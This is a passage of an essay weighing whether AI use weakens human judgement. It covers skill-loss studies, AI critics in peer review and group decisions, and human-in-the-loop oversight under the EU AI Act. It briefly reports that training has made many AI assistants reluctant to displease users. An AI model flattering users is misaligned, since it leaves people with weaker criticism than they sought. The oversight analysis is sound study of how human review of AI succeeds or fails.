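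This is good evidence that students use AI on word problems, but weaker evidence that they learn less as a result. The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the study-time records and the test results come from different groups of students. The fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both the fall under supervision and the rise without it. But the rise may simply mean that students use AI during unsupervised tests. The fall could then have a separate cause, such as weaker reading among students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted.

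Other recent work suggests that the effect depends on how people use the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, although they may also have been struggling more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more of the pattern that the study associates with AI improved more slowly, unless they had links to elite contests. One interpretation is that contests which ban AI select people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

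One study even found that beginners learned more with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. With only three people in each group, a single gifted trainee could account for much of the difference. Still, such a system could plausibly teach, because it marks a spot while the trainee is looking at the same picture. Unlike a student who pastes in a word problem and copies out the answer, the trainee still has to decide what the spot is.

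### People who were corrected but not taught

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that argued with people, so their results bear more directly on criticism. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions. In each, they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. When someone was wrong, the chatbot acknowledged their reasoning and presented evidence against it, some from a web search. Participants then rated the items again and judged some new ones alone.

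The chatbot did well as a critic of particular beliefs. People who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and accuracy on the items discussed rose by about 21 percentage points. But participants got no better at spotting fakes by themselves. Their accuracy before talking to the chatbot was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, though the difference was not statistically significant. On new items judged immediately after talking to it, their accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

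That last figure has attracted the most attention, but it doesn't show that the AI damaged anyone's judgement. Participants seem to have partly recovered by the start of the next session, which suggests tiredness or a temporary dependence on the chatbot. No group did the same task without AI, so the study also can't rule out boredom or harder later items. The finding that people didn't improve is better supported, which matters to anyone who hopes an AI critic will make its users better critics of their own ideas.

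The chatbot's method may explain why so little carried over. Telling someone that no news outlet reported a riot in San Francisco teaches them about one picture, but it helps with the next only if they also think to search for other reports. People tended to do better on fake items afterwards when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions. However, the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so some links would have turned up by chance.

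It is also unclear whether a human critic would have taught them more. If the café owner's former partner tells her that the first shop took nearly two years to break even, she may correct this forecast without learning to check the next one against her own accounts.

### What people say about their own thinking

The researchers also asked participants open-ended questions about the chatbot and compared their answers from the first and last sessions. Of the 67 participants, 18 went from doubting the chatbot to trusting it, and some of them said it had taught them to identify true information, although the group as a whole had not improved. People can evidently be wrong about how AI has affected their abilities, which is a problem for research that relies on self-reports.

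Liu and colleagues class two widely cited works as correlational. One is a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers reported reductions in mental effort. The other is Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), on offloading and critical thinking. Both are reasonable grounds for running experiments, but neither can show a decline in judgement.

People who report less effort with AI are describing how the work feels, which doesn't show whether their skills have weakened. The café owner may find it much easier to write to suppliers now that the assistant drafts her letters, and still write good ones when the internet is down. To find out, somebody would have to compare letters she wrote alone before and after she got the assistant. A correlation doesn't show what caused it. If heavy users of AI score lower on a test of critical thinking, AI may have weakened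 their thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also use more AI. Younger people might also use more AI and score lower for unrelated reasons.

Measuring the brain doesn't remove these problems. Zhou mentions a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the lowest neural engagement on an electroencephalogram, which records electrical activity through the scalp. The experiment was small, and this result was measured while people had the AI. Someone who lets ChatGPT write an essay does less work, so lower engagement is unsurprising, and we can't tell from it how well the same person would write a month later without help.

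### Skills that people can afford to lose

Even if people do lose skills, they may not miss them. The café owner's till adds up the day's takings, and if she has become slow at doing this by hand, she is no worse at running a café. Losing a skill matters if something else depends on it. Liu and colleagues argue that pupils need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though fractions may look like a job for a calculator. This is a good reason to be careful with children, but a much weaker one for adults who learned algebra decades ago.

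People have had this fear about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objected that writing would make people forgetful, and later generations worried about calculators and satellite navigation. The fear had some basis, as Liu and colleagues cite research in which people who hand mental work to a tool risk doing worse without it. But most people seem to have decided that the tools were worth that risk.

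Rismanchian and colleagues reply that calculators did not cause the loss of knowledge they attribute to AI, because a student with a calculator still has to choose the method. The distinction is sensible, but they can't test the claim about calculators with their data, which begin in 2015, long after calculators reached classrooms.

Unaided skill matters even less when a tool is always available. If an endoscopist always uses AI, patients care how many adenomas the endoscopist finds with it. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* summarises a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. If that gain lasts, patients at the sites with AI are better off, however well their endoscopists would do without it.

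This argument works well for finding polyps, but less well for judgement, because people need judgement to check the tool. If the till charges £400 for a coffee, the owner will notice, however bad her arithmetic has become. But to notice that a six-month forecast is too optimistic, she needs much of the knowledge it would take to make a better one. An assistant can always be available and still be wrong, and if she asks a second one and the two disagree, she still has to decide which to believe. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones. Anyone whose job is to review automated decisions also needs to stay skilled.

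However, checking can be easier than doing. Most people can't solve Wason's card puzzle alone but accept the right answer once someone explains it, so a person might lose the ability to produce a good argument and still recognise one. Regularly checking an AI's work might even help maintain that ability. The experiments on fractions, polyps and headlines don't show whether someone who takes every plan to an assistant gets worse at judging plans. The café owner knows how slowly a café gains regulars because she spent nearly two years watching her own takings and worrying about them. A newcomer whose assistant has done the books since opening day may have the same figures but may never have had to explain a bad month.

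## Whether AI can be a good critic

So far the café owner has shown her assistant a plan she likes and asked what it thinks. She could instead ask for the strongest reasons to expect the second café to fail. If assistants answer such requests well, people could get more criticism than ever before, and only those who never ask for it would lose out.

An AI critic has several advantages. Her former partner has to be free for the evening, and an accountant charges by the hour, but the assistant can read the lease, the accounts and the forecast at midnight, and read them again after she changes the plan. It has some knowledge of commercial property, employment law and catering, and no friendship to protect. It is also cheap. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a large AI conference, gave an AI review to each of 22,977 papers in less than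 a day, for under a dollar per paper.

At work, an AI critic can also raise objections without risking a promotion. Anthea Roberts, in *The Devil's Advocate*, describes such a tool at Dragonfly Thinking and calls it "A devil without a career to lose". In her example, a team hears an exciting proposal on Monday and receives twelve pages of AI criticism on Tuesday. On Wednesday the technical lead points to one section and says the team needs to deal with it. The lead had known about the problem all along but couldn't safely raise it alone, so the AI's main contribution here is to make it safer for a human to speak up.

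Roberts also reports that people find criticism easier to take from an AI because they don't suspect it of having a motive. The Humanizers' *Why We Swallow AI Criticism Like Candy*, an opinion essay, describes writers who get defensive when an editor questions a paragraph but happily ask ChatGPT to tear apart the whole article. The claim is plausible, but neither piece offers data, and Roberts is writing about her own organisation's tool.

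The experiments on quarrels and politics give only limited support to the idea that criticism is easier to take from an AI. In Cheng and colleagues' study, labelling a reply as AI made little difference to its influence, and Rathje and colleagues' participants saw chatbots that disagreed with them as biased. Neither experiment tested how people take criticism of their own work. If AI criticism is easier to take, relying on it may weaken people's ability to accept criticism from each other, which the Humanizers essay argues is a skill that needs practice.

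### Finding planted errors

Researchers have tested AI critics mainly on scientific papers. Some journals publish their reviewers' comments, which researchers can compare with an AI's. Researchers can also put mistakes into a paper and count how many the AI finds.

*Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared GPT-4's comments on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals with those of human reviewers. About 31% of GPT-4's comments matched a given reviewer's, similar to the 29% overlap between two human reviewers. To check whether GPT-4 was making generic remarks, the researchers also compared its comments with reviews of a different paper from the same journal. The share that matched at least one reviewer fell from 58% to 1%. GPT-4 was evidently responding to the particular paper, although a comment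 can match a reviewer's and still be wrong.

Planting errors in papers is a stricter test, because the researchers know what is wrong. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on 783 altered papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had the AI systems review unaltered copies to see how often they raised false alarms.

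| Test | Planted errors | Best system found | Weakest system found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues, AI research | 783 | 64% | 43% | Not measured |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 71% | 30% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 1% | Under 9% for 10 of 12 systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | 2% | Under 10% for 6 of 11 systems |

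No human reviewers took these tests, so we don't know whether people would have found more, though few would read as closely for under a dollar.

The choice of model matters a good deal. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee's report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Long, detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37% and Claude's to 53%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's. Someone who just types "What's wrong with this?" may therefore get much weaker criticism than the same model could give, and will have no way of telling.

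The false alarm rate is the share of complaints about clean papers that were judged clearly false in a check run mostly by other AI models. The rates are low overall but much higher for complaints about mathematics. Across the leading systems, 30% of these were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Even correct complaints take time to read. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so an author would have had to read about 51 comments per paper to find seven planted errors. Some of the other comments probably pointed to real flaws already in the papers, but nobody checked.

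### AI and human reviewers compared

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

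| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but when they were right, their points tended to matter more. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column was statistically significant. The models may also have benefited from a limit of five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine, which probably included some minor ones.

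The AI reviewers' most common fault was not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper from CERN didn't give outsiders enough detail to reproduce the result. The detail was indeed missing, but physicists at CERN keep such material within the collaboration, and nobody expects them to publish it. The models also reported things as missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias, although the authors had described the correction in eight lines and an equation. However, the AI reviewers did read the computer code that came with a paper, which one of the scientists admitted rarely doing because it takes so long.

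### Whether anyone changes anything

A critic can be right and still have no effect. The best evidence on whether AI criticism has an effect comes from a randomised trial at ICLR, another large AI conference, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). The AI criticised the reviewers rather than the papers, pointing out vague comments, rude remarks and questions that the paper had already answered. When one reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", the AI replied that the paper gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

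Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted 17.7% of all the suggestions. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, although those 100 reviews came from reviewers who had used most of the suggestions they got. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acceptance rates don't show whether the decisions got better, since a conference can accept the same share of papers while choosing different ones.

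Authors who hadn't asked for criticism responded much less. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,020 papers posted online in early 2024, and emailed AI feedback on half of them to their authors. In the following month, the feedback led to about one extra revised version for every 200 papers, a relative increase of 12.55%, because few authors revise in any given month. Many authors may never have opened the email. The control group got no email, so for some authors the message may just have been a reminder to finish their revisions.

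The increase was clearest among less established authors and those outside English-speaking countries, who presumably have fewer colleagues to ask for feedback. The estimates for other authors were small and not statistically significant, which fits the idea that AI criticism helps most where there is no human critic to replace. But the effect is so small in absolute terms that the comparison between groups is unreliable.

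In a survey of AAAI reviewers and senior committee members, only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. They and the papers' authors still rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including spotting technical errors. People can apparently value a critic's work without acting on the criticism, though a reviewer who has already found the same faults has no reason to change their view.

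### AI devil's advocates

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested AI criticism during live discussion. They asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Every group saw a prediction from an AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. In most groups, a second AI, based on GPT-3.5, joined the chat as a devil's advocate. It opposed either the group's majority or the first AI's prediction, and it either posted three objections at the start or kept responding throughout.

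Of the four versions, only the one that kept arguing against the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was small and only just statistically significant (P = 0.047), which could easily happen by chance when researchers test four versions. It also came mainly from cases like those the predicting AI had trained on, and not from cases of Black defendants with few previous offences, which that AI got wrong most often. Groups with this version were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. Nemeth's remark that people like the effects of dissent but dislike dissenters may apply to AI as well.

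Arguing against the majority, as a traditional devil's advocate does, had no clear effect. That fits Nemeth's finding that assigned dissent is less effective than sincere dissent. But only 40 groups had this kind of advocate, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

An AI devil's advocate may help group members who already disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes groups of senior and junior members in which an AI challenged the prevailing view. One junior member felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another member wondered whether the AI was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

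An AI can have more influence when it argues with one person at a time, as it did in Rani and colleagues' study of fake news. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answer. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgement when the sacrifice meant pulling a switch, and 37% did when it meant pushing a man off a bridge.

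Tamura and colleagues' experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without a counterargument, so some participants might have changed their answers anyway. More importantly, ChatGPT took whichever side the participant had rejected, so it would have argued against good answers as well as bad ones. The experiment therefore shows that AI can persuade people by disagreeing with them, but not that their views improve as a result. Participants who were less confident at the start were more likely to switch. That is reasonable, but it means that an AI critic may have the least effect on people who are confidently wrong.

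### How an AI compares with a useful critic

A useful critic is independent, knows the case, is willing to displease, persists and has something at stake. An AI assistant is fairly independent if the café owner gives it her plan without saying what she hopes to hear. It will probably be less independent if it helped write the plan or has a profile of her from past conversations.

The assistant has a lot of general information about cafés but very little about hers. She can give it her accounts, which would let it work out how long the first shop took to break even. But she has to think of doing so, and she may not realise that the most useful facts are relevant. The reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study had a similar problem even with the full paper, because much of what a specialist knows about a field isn't written in any one paper.

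Training has made many AI assistants reluctant to displease users, even though they have nothing to fear from doing so. The best recent models resist mistaken claims well, however, and clear instructions can change how the others behave. For example, Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot was much harder to push into a wrong answer than the default one.

That kind of persistence matters because an objection does little good if the critic withdraws it as soon as the owner pushes back. A former partner can also persist by bringing up the forecast again next week, even if the owner would rather talk about something else, but most assistants wait for her to start the conversation.

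An AI has no stake in the outcome. Roberts thinks this makes its criticism clearer, and it does rule out envy and office politics. But the partner has a reason to be careful, because he will have to face the owner if he talks her out of a good lease or into a bad one. The company behind the assistant cares about its general reputation, but it will probably never hear how the café did.

By this account, an AI is most like an anonymous reviewer of a scientific paper, but faster and better read. It is useful for finding objections to what is written, but it can't adequately replace someone who has watched the owner run a café.

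### Criticism that people can switch off

The owner has more control over an AI critic than over her partner. If she dislikes its objections, she can ask whether the plan is good overall, start again with a more hopeful description of the new street, or close the window. More than half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred an agreeable AI, so many people may never ask for criticism.

Organisations can avoid part of this problem by running AI critiques without waiting for someone to ask. Roberts suggests that every major initiative should trigger one automatically, much like a financial review. ICLR's system similarly posted feedback about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Reviewers could still ignore the feedback, as people can with human critics, and nearly three-quarters of those who received it left their reviews unchanged. In private life, though, the person who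 would rather not read the critique is usually the only one who could set it up.

### Objections made to order

An AI told to object will object to anything. If the owner of a plan asks for five reasons why it will fail, she will get five whether the plan is good or bad, so the number of objections is no evidence of the plan's quality. Some of the objections may also be false. Litvak notes that models sometimes raise illogical or fake errors that authors have to push back on. Even Roberts's example of a helpful AI critique cites a 73% failure rate for similar projects, and the team would need to trace that figure before relying on it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study with an AI devil's advocate, instructs the model to give strong reasons for a rival candidate but not to make up facts about the candidates.

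This is a fair objection to counting an AI's complaints, but a weaker one to reading them. A criticism can be sound regardless of who makes it or why. If the assistant says that the first shop took nearly two years to break even, the owner can check her accounts, even though the assistant would have argued the opposite on request. Most of the criticisms that Kim and colleagues collected from AI reviewers were correct, although the models had produced them on request.

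A critic's sincerity matters more when there is no way to look up whether the criticism is true. Suppose the assistant argues that she will come to resent the extra hours. If her partner said this, she would know that he believed it and had some reason to. When an assistant says it on request, she learns only that someone could make the argument, as with any assigned devil's advocate, and she still has to decide whether it is true of her.

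### One critic for millions of people

Millions of people now take their plans to a handful of models. If one of these models tends to underestimate how long a new café takes to find customers, café owners everywhere may make the same mistake at the same time. Human critics also make mistakes, but these vary from one critic to another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that the errors of human reviewers partly cancel out when a conference combines their views, whereas models that learned from similar data share biases.

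Kim and colleagues found good evidence of this similarity. They compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, each from a different reviewer, and counted how often both made the same point about the same thing. This happened in about 21% of pairs from two different AI models and about 3% of pairs from two humans. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the AI reviews were shorter and so produced fewer pairs, but the difference is still large. A rough calculation from the average lengths suggests that two AI reviews of about four points each would have three or four matches, while two human reviews of about nine points each would have two or three.

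One way to catch more errors is to ask several different models. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 alone caught at most 71 of the 100 errors, but all the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. So it is worth getting a second opinion from another company's model, but probably not from the same model again.

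However, the models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. If the seven general-purpose models had missed errors independently, all seven would have missed fewer than one error in 100, but they missed nine. Part of the overlap may be because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. Using every system also produces a lot to read. The eleven sets of reviews that Litvak lists contain 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, with many repetitions.

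Mixing AI and human critics seems to work better than adding more AI. Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's points overlapped with a human's in only about 5% of pairs, only slightly more often than two humans' points did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had raised, and most of these were correct. But all three AI reviewers together covered only 46% of the specific criticisms that the humans made.

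The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper rather than changed it. In one case, the missing text was the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, which a careful reviewer would have asked about. The most serious weakness in the café owner's plan is also an omission. It doesn't mention that many regulars came because she was behind the counter. Three assistants could each give her a sensible list of objections without mentioning this, while her former partner would think of it at once because he was there.

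## What it means to keep a human in the loop

When an organisation doesn't trust an AI system to catch its own mistakes, it usually has a person check the output. Premise 5 of the worry is that this formal review doesn't catch what the AI and its user have already missed. Whether this is true depends on what the reviewer can see and do, and "human in the loop" covers very different jobs.

### In, on and out of the loop

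A human is in the loop if an automated output takes effect only after a person has reviewed or approved it. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If nobody can step in, the human is out of the loop.

The café owner may well have all three arrangements. Her assistant drafts an email to the landlord and waits for her to press send. Her ordering software buys milk every night and shows her the order, which she can cancel until five in the morning. She sleeps until six, so she is on the loop in theory but out of it in practice. Her card company's fraud filter declines a customer's payment without anyone reviewing it.

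Anyone who asks an assistant for advice is in the loop by definition, because advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. But being in the loop is very weak evidence that the person will notice a mistake.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective at it if and only if they meet four conditions:

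1. Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough to see a risk and what would reduce it.
3. Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

The reviewer's power has to be real. Sterz and colleagues call an ineffective means of intervening a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a report to an office that ignores it. They treat time and competence as things that help a person meet the four conditions, not as separate conditions. A reviewer needs both enough time and enough knowledge of the subject to understand a case.

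Some errors are impossible for any reviewer to detect. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), how well oversight works depends partly on whether errors are detectable at all. If an applicant's file gives the wrong income and contains nothing to contradict it, even the most careful official will approve the wrong decision.

### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose a council clerk approves 200 AI decisions on housing benefit in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Her screen shows the applicant's name, the recommended decision and two lines of reasons. The payslips and tenancy agreement are in another system, and a file takes ten minutes to read properly. Even if she took no breaks and did nothing else, she could read only 45 files a day and would have to approve the other 155 unread.

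The clerk used to decide these claims herself, so she is competent, at least until she gets out of practice. She also has the power to override the output, and nobody has told her to approve everything. But an override requires a written report and an approval doesn't, and her manager counts the cases she closes. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who expect to have trouble justifying an override may leave an output alone even when they doubt it.

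The clerk also reads the recommendation before anything else. Sterz and colleagues point to research on anchoring, in which a first figure or verdict draws attention to the evidence that fits it. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to consider the defendant high-risk. The clerk's work is also dull, which makes it hard to concentrate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) attributes this more to the job than to the person, and suggests that reviewers are more likely to have the right intentions if the work is motivating and satisfying.

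The council could give a clerk 40 cases a day, put the documents next to the recommendation, and ask her for a reason both when she approves and when she refuses. But it would then need five clerks to do the work of one, and it may have bought the system to save on clerks.

### The café owner as sole reviewer

The café owner is in almost the opposite position from the clerk. She can reject the assistant's advice without filling in a form, she has until Friday to think about it, and her own savings are at risk. She also knows more about running a café than the clerk can learn about any applicant from the screen.

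The owner has less information than the clerk. The clerk at least knows where the missing documents are, but the owner cannot see from the assistant's reply that it has left out the regulars. She can check the first shop's sales in her accounts, but she has no record of how many people will come to the new one. She may also lack the competence to judge what the assistant says about the lease.

The owner also has mixed motives, because she wants to open a second café and is the only person looking for reasons not to. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar problem for a hiring manager who also has to check that an AI system treats applicants fairly. The two jobs conflict if fairness means interviewing people who look weaker on paper.

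The bank's lending officer would be a second reviewer and could refuse the loan. But if the owner offers her house as security, the loan can be safe for the bank even when the sales forecast is badly wrong.

### When checking makes decisions worse

Reviewers can change right answers as well as wrong ones, so a conscientious review can still do harm. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. Then:

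change in accuracy = c(1 − p) − fp

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, she raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. Each 1% of right answers that she overrides lowers it by 0.9 points. Her review therefore lowers accuracy overall once she overrides more than about 5.6% of the right answers (5 ÷ 90). The table applies this to the clerk's 200 decisions, again assuming she corrects half of the errors.

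| AI accuracy | Errors per day | Errors corrected | Wrong overrides that cancel the gain | As a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |

With the most accurate system, the clerk corrects one error a day, and a single mistaken override cancels it out.

Real reviewers can exceed these limits. The nurses and physicians tested by Choudhury and colleagues rejected half of the wrong recommendations and about 16% of the right ones. At those rates, reviewers would lower the accuracy of any system that was right more than about three-quarters of the time. However, more than half of the recommendations in that experiment were wrong, and people who work with a mostly accurate system would probably reject fewer recommendations.

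The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If a wrongful refusal leaves a family unable to pay its rent, preventing it may be worth making several wrongful payments. If each error the clerk corrects matters ten times as much as each one she introduces, the limit at 99% accuracy rises from 0.5% to about 5%.

An organisation can also make human review more likely to work by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, this makes the joint decisions of person and system more accurate.

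Suppose the 99% system passes ten doubtful cases a day to the clerk, including one of its two errors. It is right on nine of those ten (90%), so her limit is again 5.6%, and she has 45 minutes for each file. The other error goes through unseen.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly what a reviewer does.

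The researchers measured effect size with Hedges' g, which is much like the d in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

When people were better than the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

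In one of the experiments, adding people to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. On bird photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 photographs.

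Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, which fits both examples. If they are right, the café owner should be fairly good at reviewing advice about her regulars and poor at reviewing advice about her lease, even though she probably wants a reviewer more for the lease.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was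 better (g = −0.35).

AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from searching the literature to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. Their evidence on human review therefore received rather little human review, but it agrees with their earlier, conventional analysis, which is reassuring.

Neither average means that a council should dismiss its clerks. The tasks varied enormously, and the council would first have to know that the AI does better than the clerks on the council's own cases. There may also be better ways to combine clerks and AI. In the update, results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, an association that is exploratory but plausible. For example, a clerk could telephone applicants whose papers are unclear, which the AI can't do from the file, instead of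 repeating work that the AI does better.

### When the AI is far ahead

As AI systems improve, more reviewers will be checking systems that do the task better than they do. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results. The system worked through simulated cases, asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results came in. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

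These figures suggest how difficult it would be to review such a system. If a physician who solves 36 of 100 hard cases alone checks a system that solves 83, the system will be right in at least 47 cases where her own answer would have been wrong. Even if she corrected half of its 17 errors, she would make the results worse by overriding more than eight of its right answers. She would therefore have to accept the system's answer in nearly all of those 47 cases and still recognise the few cases where she should override it.

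She might do better than this implies, because once the system has named a rare disease, she can look it up and check whether the symptoms fit. The reported figures can't show how often that would work, since they compare the system with physicians who hadn't seen its answer.

The study also left out specialist teams, who would normally handle cases this hard, and it did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones in a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

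### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, so the clerk's system would probably count. The requirement would not cover a café owner asking a general assistant about a lease.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the text that Sterz and colleagues quote, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. Each requirement applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 adds that the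 organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This covers most of what a reviewer needs. But Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about the reviewer's motives, and none of the Article 14 requirements they quote covers how long a reviewer should have for each case. A council could train its clerk, give her an override button and still send her 200 decisions a day. A court would have to decide whether that was effective oversight, and the Act doesn't define "effective".

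Sterz and colleagues also think the mention of automation bias looks out of place, since it is only one of many biases, and tiredness or boredom can do as much damage. Awareness is a modest requirement anyway, since the pilots in the simulator knew the correct procedure and still shut down a healthy engine.

The EU AI Act's human oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 or August 2027, according to a European Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU, but the EU then amended the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

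### The case against relying on reviewers

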